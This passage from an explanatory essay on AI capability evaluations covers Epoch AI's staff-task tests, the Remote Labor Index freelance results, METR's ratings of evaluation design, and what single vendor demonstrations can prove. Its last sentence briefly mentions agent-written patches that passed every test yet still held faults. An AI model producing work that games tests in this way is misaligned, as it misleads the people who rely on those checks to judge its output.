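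### Work that staff and clients judge

Epoch AI tested more directly whether models could do its own employees' jobs. In an early attempt in February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says that he chose tasks that should be hard for AI, involving long-term planning, creativity and taste. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task trying to get agents to do it on their own, and they failed all three. As he acknowledges, that is not much time, so better instructions might have helped.

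The organisation then turned this into a regular test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a collection of tasks that staff do routinely, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models must find the relevant background and use the necessary tools themselves, and Epoch holds their work to the same standards as its employees' work. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) sums up the result as "not yet".

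The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the marking criteria on average, which is not the same as finishing 65% of the tasks. A chart with correct data, good colours and a misleading title might meet most of the criteria, but an editor would still send it back. How much work the models save depends on how hard it is to find and fix what is wrong.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard for employees, including the two that lead the ECI. A high ECI score therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work, even at Epoch AI, which calculates it. The sample is small, with eleven tasks from one research institute. Few of the tasks involve programming, so the result is better evidence of how broad the models' abilities are than of how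 well they code.

The same is true of the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects from Upwork, which took professionals 28.9 hours on average, according to UNU's *Beyond the hype*. Each comes with the client's original brief, the files needed and the work the client paid for. The projects include web development and data analysis, but also architectural drawings, video and music production.

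A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.8%. According to UNU, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 2.1% and GPT-5 at 1.7%. These rates amount to six, two, five and four of the 240 projects, so the agents' ranking means very little.

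GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of the freelance projects, well below what its results on software tasks would predict. On METR's original suite, it had a 50% horizon of 138 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points predicts a success rate of about 11% on software tasks that take a person 28.9 hours, the average length of the freelance projects, and many of the projects must have been shorter than that. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work, because an agent that can write a good program may have no way of judging how an animation looks. The result is a good reason not to extend claims about coding to remote work in general, but it is only weak evidence against the claims about coding.

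### METR's tests of judgement

METR's staff saw no use for any of the evaluations that models designed in the November update. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Presumably a design can clear that bar even if METR wouldn't use it. So the models seem to be improving at this kind of work, though two verbal grades a year apart can't show whether they are improving as fast as they are at coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

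OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. In interviews that The Rundown AI summarises, they credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

### What a chosen demonstration can prove

Companies often support their claims with a single impressive project. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model could keep working on a complex task for more than 30 hours. People soon compared this figure with METR's much shorter time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model released two months later, had a 50% horizon of just under five hours.

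The two figures don't conflict, because thirty hours is how long the model ran, not how long a person would have needed. The run shows that a 2025 agent could keep going for more than a day without getting hopelessly stuck, but not how often this happened. Running that long is real progress from the 2023 agents that repeated the same failed command.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an engineer in a later Anthropic demonstration asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The finished system starts on a laptop and has its own core, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

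If the account is accurate, it refutes anyone who thought that agents couldn't produce a large working program in this way. One success is enough for that. But it can't establish a success rate, because a company naturally publishes the attempt that worked. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. Anthropic may well have needed only one attempt, but a reader who sees only the success can't tell how many there were.

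Despite its size, an operating system is also an unusually favourable project for agents in some ways. Nobody depended on earlier versions, so the agents could not break anything people were using. Textbooks and open-source projects explain how to build one, and the model has almost certainly trained on many of them. The engineer asked for a prototype, which left a lot of design freedom. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, have to fit their serving code into a system that is already in use, and they succeed a quarter of the time.

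The project's cost is also unknown. If all 1,000 subagents had run for the whole eight days, they would have worked for 192,000 hours, about 96 years of full-time work for one person. The real total could be far lower, since many subagents may have run only briefly. Without that total, one can't tell whether the project was done cheaply or with an enormous budget.

Demonstrations are better evidence when outsiders can examine the whole result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI notes that the project's public revision history lists 14 manuscripts as revised and three as withdrawn the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Publishing a demonstration's code in the same way would let programmers check it for the kinds of faults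 that METR's maintainers found in patches that had passed every test.
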